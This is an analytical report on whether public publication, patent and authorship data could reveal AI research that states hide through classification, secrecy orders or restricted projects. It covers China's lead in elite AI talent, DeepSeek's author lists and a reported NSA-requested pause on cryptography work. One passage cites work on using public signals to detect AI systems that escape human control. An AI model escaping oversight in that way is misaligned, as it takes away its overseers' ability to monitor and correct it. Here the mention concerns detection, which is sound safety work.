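More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to Ma and Yang's 2026 edition of the Carnegie Endowment's talent tracker. The 2025 NeurIPS conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of these researchers. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories came from OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions, where researchers enter their own details. It also reports that the study used AI tools and that people checked their work.

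The table compares their results with the 2019 figures from Sheehan and Zhuang. In these studies, "Chinese-origin" researchers are those whose first degree is from a university in China.

| Conference year | Authors working in the US | Authors working in China | Chinese-origin authors | Chinese-origin authors who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
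| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 57% | 69% |

Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different shares for 2022, with 42 percent of authors in the United States and 28 percent in China. Both sets show the same trend, but the American decline since 2022 could be 8 percentage points instead of 12.

Nearly all the elite researchers working in China are of Chinese origin, so multiplying the last two columns approximates China's total share. For 2022, 46 percent × 57 percent gives 26 percent, and for 2025, 57 percent × 69 percent gives 39 percent. If the proportion of Chinese-origin authors working in China had stayed at 57 percent, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 percent. Roughly half of China's gain therefore came from producing a larger share of the conference's authors, and half from keeping a larger proportion of them. Ma and Yang attribute the higher retention to jobs in China's AI industry and to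 tighter American visa rules.

A country's share of authors can fall while the number working there rises. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, about 60 percent more of them worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, and the number in China more than tripled.

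The United States also still attracts far more researchers than it loses. Ma and Yang report a net American gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and a net Chinese loss of 1,729. These figures seem to compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so they include moves from decades ago as well as recent ones. About 34 percent of the sample of just over 10,000 people work in the United States, and 13 percent took their first degree there. The difference, 21 percent of the sample, is almost exactly the reported gain.

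Ma and Yang did not trace every author, and if the missing authors had incomplete online profiles, the sample could favor one country. Authors in China would need to be about 19 percent more likely than those in the United States to have a complete profile for the two countries' true shares to be equal. That is possible, so China's lead in 2025 is not certain. The change since 2022 is much harder to explain this way. The ratio of researchers in China to those in the United States doubled in three years, and incomplete profiles could explain all of that increase only if they had distorted the ratio by a factor of two.

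### The researchers who stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang followed their 100 US-based researchers from 2019 to 2025 to check whether many departures from the United States could explain a rise in the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China. At the end of that period, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a group this small, chance could shift the 87 percent figure by about seven points in either direction. It is close to the roughly 90 percent of Chinese PhD students who have historically stayed in the United States long term.

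Most of the change, then, probably comes from younger researchers who never moved to the United States. The two studies are compatible because they follow different people. The researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked had settled in the United States by 2019, when many authors at the 2025 conference were probably still students.

The few who left can still matter a great deal. Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded startups. Yang Zhilin founded one of these startups, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

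Sheehan and Zhuang assigned each institution to the country where it has its headquarters. A researcher in an American company's Beijing laboratory would count as working for a US institution, so the 87 may include a few people who live in China.

Their method is also close to what an analyst looking for secret work would need, because they fixed a list of 100 names and then looked for every person on it. They found a current institution for all 100, but finding no disappearances in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The list also left out researchers who were already working in China, whom a Chinese military institute could most easily recruit. And a researcher with a public job at a university can do classified work on the side.

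### The authors behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shook technology markets in January 2025, had released five main papers by the following month. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the papers' 223 authors in OpenAlex and found career affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

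A count of papers would show none of this, nor how the company organizes its work. Thirty-one people are listed as authors on all five papers. The V3 paper lists 148 authors in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance, so its author count overstates the number of researchers. The R1 paper lists 18 of its 194 contributors as "core."

In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart added two more papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. A core of 31 people appeared on all seven papers, so the original team seems to have stayed together. If 20 of them had been missing from the latest paper, the author lists would have shown it, even though the company's paper count would still have been seven.

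Such a gap could have an innocent explanation, because companies change their rules about who counts as an author. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design as contributors but not authors. Forty of them became authors of later papers, perhaps without any change in their jobs. A company that went back to the stricter rule would appear to lose dozens of people.

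The databases can also confuse people who share a name. OpenAlex lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors, and one author's record combines the University of California, Los Angeles, with Optica, a professional society for optics. These are unlikely employers for people who build language models, so some of the entries probably belong to other researchers with the same names. If so, Zegart and Johnston's estimate that a quarter of the authors had American experience is too high. Namesakes' papers may also have inflated the average of 4,541 citations for the nine authors recorded as having spent five or more years in the United States.

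This kind of error could hide a change that an analyst is looking for. If a researcher moved to a secret project and stopped publishing, but a namesake kept writing papers, the combined record would look as active as before. Missing data are also a problem. In the 2026 update, Johnston and Zegart knew the affiliations of only 271 of the 356 authors.

### What one conference leaves out

Ma and Yang say they use NeurIPS alone because it lets them compare years, captures the researchers most likely to advance the field, and extends a series that goes back to 2019. These are good reasons for a ranking, but NeurIPS covers only part of AI, and the drone group might well present its work at a robotics conference instead. DeepSeek posted its five papers to arXiv, which would not by itself put any of their authors in the Carnegie sample.

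The results also depend on how analysts count the people at the conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist in which half of the presenting researchers at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China. Ma and Yang's figure is 57 percent. The difference could come from who is in the sample and what counts as the start of a career. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) mapped the authors' institutions for every accepted paper and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs, which fits the Carnegie study's picture of two dominant countries.

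The conference also does not select the same kind of group each time. It accepted 21.6 percent of submissions in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022, and the number of accepted papers quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. Some researchers in the latest sample might not have been accepted at a smaller conference. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University was in 2025, but a company that publishes less will fall in this ranking even if it employs as many researchers as before.

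A broader dataset would solve some of these problems. Stanford HAI's AI Index has one that counts the people behind AI papers, models and data collections, including 220,520 in the United States and 50,460 in India. It also shows that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. But it does not cover China, so it cannot show whether researchers based there have stopped publishing.

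## How does a state take AI research out of the public record?

A government can keep research from being published by classifying it, reviewing manuscripts before publication or blocking a patent. It can also allow publication but make the papers hard for foreigners to find, or hard to connect with a military laboratory. Each method affects a different part of the record, so an analyst who counts papers will notice some methods and miss others.

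### Classification and review in the United States

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the American rules for classified information. It has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure would do to national security. The order covers information that the government, its employees and its contractors produce, as well as information from other governments. It would not normally cover a professor's privately funded research on drone swarms, but it might if the professor did the work under a defense contract.

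A 1985 US presidential directive, NSDD-189, protects most university research from restriction. Fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish, stays unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work before it awards the grant or contract. A project that starts out classified therefore never enters a corpus, and an analyst can notice only that its members dropped open work to join it.

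Prepublication review is harder to notice, because a paper that was delayed or lost a result still counts as one paper once it appears. People who have had access to classified information usually have to show manuscripts on related subjects to a government agency before publishing. The reviewers may hold a paper up for months or ask the author to remove a result.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to inventors with no connection to the government. Nestor (2026) describes the procedure in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. Patent office staff compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects and send any matches to the relevant government agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order. The current list is secret, but the most recent public version, from 1971,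 includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons.

While a secrecy order is in force, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) will not publish the application or grant the patent, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). Each order lasts a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly if an agency asks. Some orders mainly prevent unlawful exports and let the inventor file in certain foreign countries. Others apply the normal rules for classified material to applications that contain it, and general orders cover the remaining cases. The office expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order. The patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, puts the penalty for disclosure at a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

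| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the patent office, as compiled by Aftergood in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures have weaker sources. Hansen gives the last two, and the others come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article that contains material newer than its stated date. The 2025 figures are consistent with the official total for 2024, since 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543.

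New orders nearly tripled in 2024 and then fell back below their 2023 level. From 2023 to 2024, orders on classified material rose from 8 to 94, the Navy's requests from 55 to 168, and the Air Force's from 43 to 113. The jump could reflect an increase in secret inventions, a change in how the Pentagon reviews applications, or the clearing of a backlog. The counts are not broken down by technology, so outsiders cannot tell how many orders concern AI.

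The total number of orders in force is an even worse guide to current work. From 2020 to 2025, the office issued 776 orders and lifted 111, so at most 12 percent of the orders in force at the end of 2025 can come from those six years. The rest date from before October 2019 and cannot concern recent language models.

A count of AI patents would not reveal the missing ones either. The patent office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that it received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, or roughly 4,700 for every secrecy order it issued. Even if every new order in 2025 had concerned AI, the loss would have been less than 1 percent of the roughly 16,000 AI patents credited to the United States each year. Most orders also cover inventions by the government or its contractors, according to Nestor, and many of those might have stayed secret anyway.

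An analyst may wait decades to learn about an invention kept secret, and some inventions may never reappear. The inventor of one cipher device applied for a patent in 1936, and the patent office granted it in 2000. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any of the inventions released from secrecy that year had since been patented, the office had no record of one.

Secrecy orders are also poorly suited to AI, where researchers often publish before applying for a patent. American law lets inventors apply up to a year after publishing an invention. Nestor argues that a 2013 reform broadened this grace period and weakened the Act, because the details may already be public when an inventor applies. If the drone group received an order after posting its preprint, the paper would stay in the corpus, but an analyst would see no patent and perhaps no follow-up papers, since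 the order would cover anything the group had not yet disclosed.

### China's rules and its shrinking public record

China has comparable tools, including a State Secrets Law revised in 2024, confidentiality review before publication, and a separate class of national defense patents. Research that these rules keep unpublished is missing from a corpus for the same reason that classified American research is.

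Foreigners are also losing access to government documents that might explain a gap in the research record. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), a study for the German think tank MERICS, found that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88 percent of its top-level documents in 2015 but only 68 percent in 2022. Disclosure of documents on science, technology and innovation began to decline after 2017. By early 2024, the science ministry had still not released its technology plan for 2021 to 2025.

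After 2019, the ministry also stopped publishing the value of grants for its National Key Projects and who had initiated the projects. A large new state grant could help explain why a laboratory has stopped publishing, but the public record is now less likely to show one. Universities were never a good source for this information, because China's rules on open government information do not apply to them.

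A document can go missing without being deliberately removed. Brussee and von Carnap found that 22 percent of links to policy documents had stopped working within two years of publication. In most of these cases, the whole website was down or had changed, so a technical fault or a site redesign is the likelier explanation. Only 2 percent of all the links led to a working site that had dropped the document.

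The restrictions on CNKI, China's main academic database, affect research counts more directly. In 2023, CNKI suspended part of its service to foreign subscribers, a step Brussee and von Carnap attribute to official investigations into its cybersecurity. East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), a notice from a company that distributes the database abroad, lists master's and doctoral theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks among the material available again by April 2024. The theses are especially useful because they can show what a laboratory's students are working on even if its senior staff publish little.

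Under the milder form of suspension that East View describes, subscribers could not download full texts but could still search the database and see abstracts and citations. Under the stricter form, they lost that access too. This matters for counting because a tracker can work from titles, authors and affiliations without the full texts.

Even full access for subscribers would not give a tracker the bulk data it needs. In May 2023, the Emerging Technology Observatory launched its Research Almanac, a dashboard of research trends that initially covered AI. Because its corpus has so few Chinese-language papers, the Observatory included only papers with an English title or abstract. This makes it easier to track change, because China's count in the Almanac will not fall if the corpus loses more papers that exist only in Chinese.

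But the Almanac's counts will now change when laboratories switch languages. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes 20 papers a year, 10 with English abstracts and 10 entirely in Chinese. If it starts publishing four of the first 10 entirely in Chinese, its output in the Almanac falls by 40 percent. The laboratory has hidden nothing from Chinese readers, and it may only be responding to a new rule about which journals count toward promotion.

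### Military authors under civilian names

A state can also leave a paper in the international record but disguise who wrote it. In 2018, ASPI documented Chinese military scientists using cover affiliations, in which they named a civilian institution on their papers instead of the military one that employed them.

Trackers take affiliations from the papers, so a cover affiliation leads them to misattribute the work. If the scientist names a real Chinese university, China's total is still correct, but the university gets credit for a military paper. If the institution does not exist, CSET's software may fail to find a country for it, and the paper may drop out of China's total.

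This makes changes at a single institution hard to interpret. A military laboratory would seem to have closed if its staff all adopted cover affiliations in the same year, and would seem to be growing fast if they all dropped them. The drone group could even move to a military institute with no change in its record, if it kept publishing under its old university address. An analyst would need other evidence to find such a move, such as a sudden change in the group's co-authors.

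Hiding a patent's sponsor can also attract attention. *DOD 2025 Analysis*, from the newsletter FedInvent, points out that some American patents on defense-funded inventions identify the sponsor only as a "classified agency." Its examples include patents on gas turbine engines, quantum computing and superconducting materials. FedInvent argues that Chinese readers can easily work out that such inventions are for the military. They could not have inferred this from an unpublished patent.

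### The cryptography pause of 2026

In December 2026, news organizations reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked AI companies to pause their research on cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

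The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further research left to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google also paused. Its sources say that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's came to a near standstill in November. These accounts rest on unnamed sources and do not fully agree. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

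The public statements confirm the discoveries but not the pause. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not name the affected algorithms.

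None of these accounts mentions a classification decision or a patent secrecy order. The NSA reportedly asked and the companies complied, which would not appear in any official count. Patent figures would have been little help anyway, since the NSA accounted for only two new secrecy orders from 2020 to 2024.

The arrangement may become more formal. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. One of its sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

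Someone counting papers from outside would have seen almost nothing of this. The companies made the discoveries while testing new models, so there was no established series of papers on them that could suddenly stop. The pause was also short. If a company normally published ten cryptography papers a year, a two-month pause would remove fewer than two. Not all such papers would have counted as AI research either, because arXiv has a separate category for cryptography, which is not one of the six that CSET used to define AI research.

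The papers that did appear could have misled an analyst checking whether Anthropic was still open about cryptography. Anthropic had recently published work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The joint statement says the secret weaknesses are unrelated to that work, but the analyst would have found these papers and might have stopped there.

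A missing paper also would not show what the researchers were doing. A tracker's count is the product of the work done and the share of it published. A pause lowers the first factor, while withholding findings lowers the second. The reports suggest that both happened. An outside observer cannot tell a cryptographer whose project is on hold from one who has joined the small team working with the NSA.

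The secret lasted for months, by VandeHei's account, and came out through the government's own warning and people who talked to reporters. Geo News describes frustration with the pause among AI researchers and cryptographers. The steps organizations took to protect themselves were also signs. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems to new encryption in several years but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and Google and Mozilla sped up their switches after the NSA's warning.

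If the restrictions last, they may eventually show up in publication data. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign AI companies to continue the research that American ones cannot do. In that case, papers on AI-assisted code-breaking would keep appearing, but fewer would have American affiliations. A clearance rule could also push foreign staff off the projects, which would change the author lists of anything the companies still published. Since CSET treats its two most recent years of data as incomplete, an analyst would probably have to wait until at least 2028 to measure either change for 2026.

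## Which changes in volume, venue or authorship could signal hidden work?

The cryptography pause of 2026 left almost no trace in the publication record, partly because the companies had no established series of papers to interrupt. Analysts would have a better chance of detecting hidden work at a state or university laboratory that has published steadily for years. If its government moved it to a restricted project, they might see changes in the number, content, venues or authorship of its papers. Its patents might also stop matching its papers.

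Researchers have suggested watching for these changes, often only in passing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on using public information to detect AI systems that escape human control, lists unusual shifts in a laboratory's hiring, purchasing or research that do not fit its stated plans. Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities*, say it is important to know when scientists "start or stop publishing" about a technology. Most of the specific indicators rest on reasoning about how researchers publish, and only a few are supported by data.

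### An invented laboratory

Suppose a 60-author laboratory at a state university studies how to coordinate drone swarms. In 2026, it publishes 80 of its country's 200 papers on the subject, and other countries publish 600. Research on the subject is growing by 10 percent a year everywhere. At the start of 2027, the government moves the whole laboratory to a restricted project. The table gives hypothetical numbers for what follows, assuming an analyst could see every published paper.

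| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's papers | 80 | 60 | 24 | 10 |
| Those reporting hardware tests | 32 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Those in international venues | 64 | 45 | 12 | 2 |
| Those with foreign co-authors | 24 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory's patent applications published | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Country's papers on the subject | 200 | 192 | 169 | 170 |
| Other countries' papers on the subject | 600 | 660 | 726 | 799 |

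The laboratory keeps publishing for a while after the move, because journals and conferences already have many of its papers by then. By 2029, it publishes only surveys and theory that government reviewers consider harmless.

### Volume: a field shrinks in one country

If papers on a subject become rarer in one country while becoming more common elsewhere, the cause is probably local, and a move into secret work is one possibility. If the subject were simply going out of fashion, papers on it should become rarer everywhere.

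In the example, the country would have published 242 papers in 2028 if it had kept growing with the rest of the world. It published 169, which is 30 percent fewer. Comparing 2028 with the 200 papers of 2026 would show a fall only half as large. A rising count can also mislead. The country's total rises by one paper in 2029 even though the laboratory is still shrinking, because growth at the country's other laboratories outweighs the loss.

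This works only in a narrow field, because one laboratory's loss would not show in a national AI total. But one group's ordinary decisions also have a large effect there, and the laboratory might have switched to a more exciting subject. The analyst could check this by counting everything its researchers publish, on any topic.

National habits may make such switches more common in some countries. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on the AI Frontier Index for the first quarter of 2026, which the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University compiled from 118,000 papers. The index describes research in mainland China as the most concentrated on popular topics and American research as broader. If Chinese laboratories leave a fading topic sooner than American ones do, Chinese output on it will fall first for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

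This indicator is also slow. The large drop comes in 2028, but CSET treats its latest two years of data as incomplete, so the figure would not be reliable until about 2030, three years after the move. The Map of Science would change even more slowly, because the Emerging Technology Observatory ranks the leading organizations in each cluster by their papers over the past five years. At the end of 2028, the laboratory would still have about 300 papers in that window and could remain near the top of the list.

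### Content: theory continues but results stop

A government that wants to protect a military advantage has more reason to hide how well a system works than the mathematics behind it. For a drone laboratory, the sensitive details might be flight tests, radio hardware and the number of drones that can fly together. For a laboratory that trains language models, they might be the number of chips, the length of the training run and the model's scores.

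These details could disappear before the papers do, because a reviewer can ask the authors to cut a result from a finished manuscript. In the invented laboratory, papers with hardware tests fall from 32 to 15 in 2027, while its other papers fall only from 48 to 45. An analyst might notice within months if the group posts preprints, but would need to read the full papers, since titles and abstracts often leave out such details.

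In industry, the most likely reason for missing details is competition. A Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40. A company that stops reporting the size of its models is therefore following a general trend. The same omission by a university laboratory would be more unusual, though a company sponsor might explain it.

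Researchers may also change how they describe their work without changing what they do. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, compared the titles and abstracts of about 4,000 computer science papers with Chinese affiliations from 2014 to 2017 with those of about 5,000 from 2019 to 2023. Security-sensitive words became less common in the Chinese papers but more common in computer science worldwide. Wagner suggests that some authors chose less politically exposed terms to keep working with foreigners. The data are preliminary, but if this interpretation is right, a drop in military-sounding language can be a sign that researchers are trying to stay in the open literature. Such a drop is weaker evidence of secrecy than the disappearance of measurements and test results from papers, which a change in wording cannot explain.

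### Venue: from conferences to domestic journals

A restricted laboratory might move its remaining papers from international conferences to domestic journals, where its government has more influence over editors and foreigners are less likely to read them. It might also stop posting preprints, because rules requiring approval before publication make it harder to upload a draft as soon as it is ready.

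Preprints could stop within weeks of a new rule, but the move to domestic journals would take a year or two to show, since papers already accepted abroad would still come out. The invented laboratory publishes 80 percent of its papers in international venues in 2026, 75 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2028.

To a tracker that does not cover the domestic journals, this change would look like a fall in publishing. If the laboratory were Chinese and its domestic papers all went to the China-based journals that CSET's sources leave out, CSET's corpus would show its output falling from 64 papers in 2026 to 12 in 2028, a drop of 81 percent, when the true drop is 70 percent. A laboratory that moved all its papers to those journals would disappear from the corpus even if it hid nothing.

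Authors also change venues when universities change the rules for promotion or funders start to reward domestic publication. Such policies usually apply to many subjects, so if the country's chemists and medical researchers are moving to domestic journals at the same rate as its drone researchers, the move is little evidence of hidden drone work. It would be harder for a general policy to explain a shift in one narrow subject while researchers in related subjects keep going to the same international conferences.

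### Authorship: the group, its partners and its sponsors

The most direct check is to fix the list of 60 authors in 2026 and count everything they publish afterward, in any field and from any institution. This count includes work by researchers who change subject or employer, which a count of the laboratory's papers would miss. It works better for a group than for individuals, who often stop publishing because they retire, fall ill or become managers. Most of a 60-person group would be unlikely to stop within two years for unrelated personal reasons, so the most likely harmless explanations are ones that affect everybody together, such as a company hiring the whole team.

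Foreign co-authors might disappear earlier. A restricted project would normally exclude foreigners, and a foreign partner can't finish a joint paper alone if half the data is now secret. In the example, joint papers fall from 24 in 2026 to 15 in 2027 and 3 in 2028.

Those 24 papers are 30 percent of the laboratory's output in 2026, which is close to a real baseline for AI. Caixin reports that about 60 percent of the papers in the AI Frontier Index involved more than one institution, and it puts the share of international collaborations between institutions at 29.9 percent. If that is a share of all papers, about half of the collaborations crossed a border. If it is a share of the collaborations alone, only about 18 percent of all papers were international. An analyst would need to know which is meant before calling a laboratory with 20 percent unusual. Even then, a laboratory's own past is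 a better standard than a worldwide average.

A falling share of joint papers is especially easy to misread, as China's record since 2018 shows. By Wagner's figures, China's papers in the Scopus database grew from about 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while those without foreign co-authors grew from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. That leaves roughly 140,000 joint papers in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025. The number of joint papers rose by nearly two-thirds, but their share fell from 23 to 18 percent because purely domestic output grew faster.

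Wagner also found that the joint share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields with enough data, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Computer science had one of the smallest declines. If secrecy or security rules had been the main cause, engineering and computer science should have lost more foreign partners than psychology. Particular laboratories may still have withdrawn, since 60 people are far too few to affect a national field. But because the share fell so widely, an analyst should count joint papers instead of relying on their share, and compare the laboratory with others in the same country.

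Even a real fall in joint papers may be due to the foreign partner. American disclosure rules and funding restrictions have made it harder to work with Chinese partners, so a university in the United States might end a collaboration that the Chinese laboratory wanted to continue. If the laboratory were also losing its European and Asian partners, American policy would be a less likely cause.

Anyone using the Map of Science for this would need to go back to the underlying papers, because the map counts the papers that each pair of countries wrote together in a cluster over ten years, which can obscure a recent drop. Suppose the invented laboratory had written 24 joint papers a year for a decade, all with partners in one country. At the end of 2028, its ten-year total would have fallen by only an eighth, from 240 to 210, although the yearly number had fallen by seven-eighths, from 24 to 3.

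The institutions and funders that authors list might change before other details of authorship, since the first papers written after a move could show the change. If dozens of people from one university department start listing a new institute in the same year, the government may have reorganized their work. They might also stop thanking a civilian science foundation and start thanking a defense agency, or nobody. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) staff already use affiliations to see which countries and institutions work together on nuclear technology, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. But universities merge departments and open institutes for many reasons, and when a five-year grant program ends, every laboratory it supported has to find a new sponsor at about the same time.

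### Patents: filings without papers, or papers without filings

A group that stops publishing but keeps filing patents has probably moved to a company that wants legal protection for its inventions and gains nothing from conference papers. The pattern could also fit a state-owned weapons maker, although a government that wants to keep an invention secret is unlikely to let the patent office publish it.

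The reverse pattern, papers without filings, could mean that the government is blocking the patents, that the group has turned to theory, or that it has run out of money for patent fees. Many university laboratories rarely file, so the comparison helps only if a group has a steady record of both papers and patent filings.

Patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, and this delay can create a false signal. The invented laboratory has filed nothing since the move, but its applications from the second half of 2026 are published in the first half of 2028. The patent office publishes 15 of its applications for every 100 papers in 2026 and 25 for every 100 in 2028, so the laboratory seems to have turned from papers to patents.

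The analyst can avoid this mistake by sorting patents by filing date. The sorted data would show a steady 12 applications a year up to the end of 2026 and none afterward, which dates the move more precisely than the papers do. The gap would become visible in the second half of 2028, when the office would normally publish six applications from the laboratory but publishes none. That is more than a year before the paper count for 2028 becomes reliable. However, six applications are not many, and a laboratory that files in batches could easily go half a year without filing any.

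### When all the signs appear together

Losing a major grant could change a laboratory's publication volume, content, venues, authorship and patents in nearly the same way as secrecy would. The laboratory would have less money for hardware tests, conference travel, visits from foreign partners and patent fees, and it would publish less as its staff left. Simultaneous changes in these indicators are therefore not independent evidence of secrecy.

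After losing a grant, many of the 60 would probably find jobs elsewhere and publish from their new institutions, in smaller groups and with new co-authors, whereas after a move to a restricted project, most would stop publishing. Most would also stop if a company hired the whole team, but the company would probably file patents or advertise a product. Tracking the fixed list of authors and checking for later patents therefore separates the explanations better than looking for more signs in the laboratory's own papers.

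A government that knows about the monitoring could also keep a few theorists publishing under the laboratory's name or plant misleading papers. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warns that deliberate disinformation could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature. Faking the normal output of 60 people would take a lot of work, but a government might need to fake only enough to make the decline look gradual.

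### Have researchers tested any of this?

The closest test comes from nuclear research. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from scientists' earlier papers whether they would publish on a civil reactor in Australia. They started with five scientists who co-wrote a 2008 paper on the reactor's cooling equipment. They sorted 29,196 papers by these scientists and their co-authors into topics and treated each scientist's career as a path from topic to topic. An algorithm learned what paths toward four destinations looked like, one of them the topic of the reactor paper. They then gave the algorithm only part of each of the five scientists' paths.

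For three of the five scientists, the algorithm picked the right destination after seeing two steps. For the other two, it did so only when they were two or three steps away from the reactor paper, and for one of these it rated another destination as equally likely. Random guessing among four destinations would get at least three of five right about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence that the method works. The test also could not measure false alarms, because all five scientists wrote the reactor paper. In the 2024 journal version, Thomas and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

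The method predicts which papers will appear, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it can detect secrecy. For that, an analyst needs to know how often groups on a clear path toward a result stop before publishing it, and how many of the groups that stopped had gone into hidden work.

Forecasts of who will work together could provide a baseline for spotting missing partners. Horawalavithana and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a model to make such forecasts, using papers on AI and nuclear science. They scored it by where the correct answer ranked among its predictions, with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In AI, it averaged 0.26 for predicting a scientist's co-authors and 0.73 for predicting the institutions a scientist would be linked to. A model that always ranked the right co-author fourth would score about the same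 as the first figure. The higher score for institutions suggests that an unexpected affiliation is easier to recognize than an unexpected co-author.

The model forecast collaborations between countries less accurately than those within them, and in the nuclear field its forecasts were least accurate for Chinese collaborations. An analyst watching China for lost foreign partners would therefore be relying on the model's weakest forecasts as a baseline.

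Wagner's data are useful mainly as a warning that such changes can have innocent explanations. It seems plausible that hidden work would cause a narrow field to shrink, test results to vanish before theory, papers to move to domestic journals, and patents to stop matching the papers, but these predictions appear to rest on reasoning alone.

### Would a secret AI project drain the open literature?

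All these indicators work only if the people who join a secret project used to publish. A government could avoid triggering most of them by recruiting engineers who never wrote papers, or students who haven't written any yet. These recruits could still read what others publish and download open models, so the project would not need to employ the scientists who produced them.

A hidden project might not need many people or much equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years. These systems are easy to copy and have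 no publication record to interrupt, so a project that relied on them could leave even fewer gaps in the literature.

A common argument is that few people can do frontier work and that other specialists know who they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or to designing or making its chips. Scher's overall estimate of the relevant researchers is in the tens of thousands.

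Scher notes that many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a larger one, so a project trying to push the frontier would eventually need far more chips and people who know how to use them. According to the draft treaty's commentary, a determined intelligence community would probably notice such a large effort.

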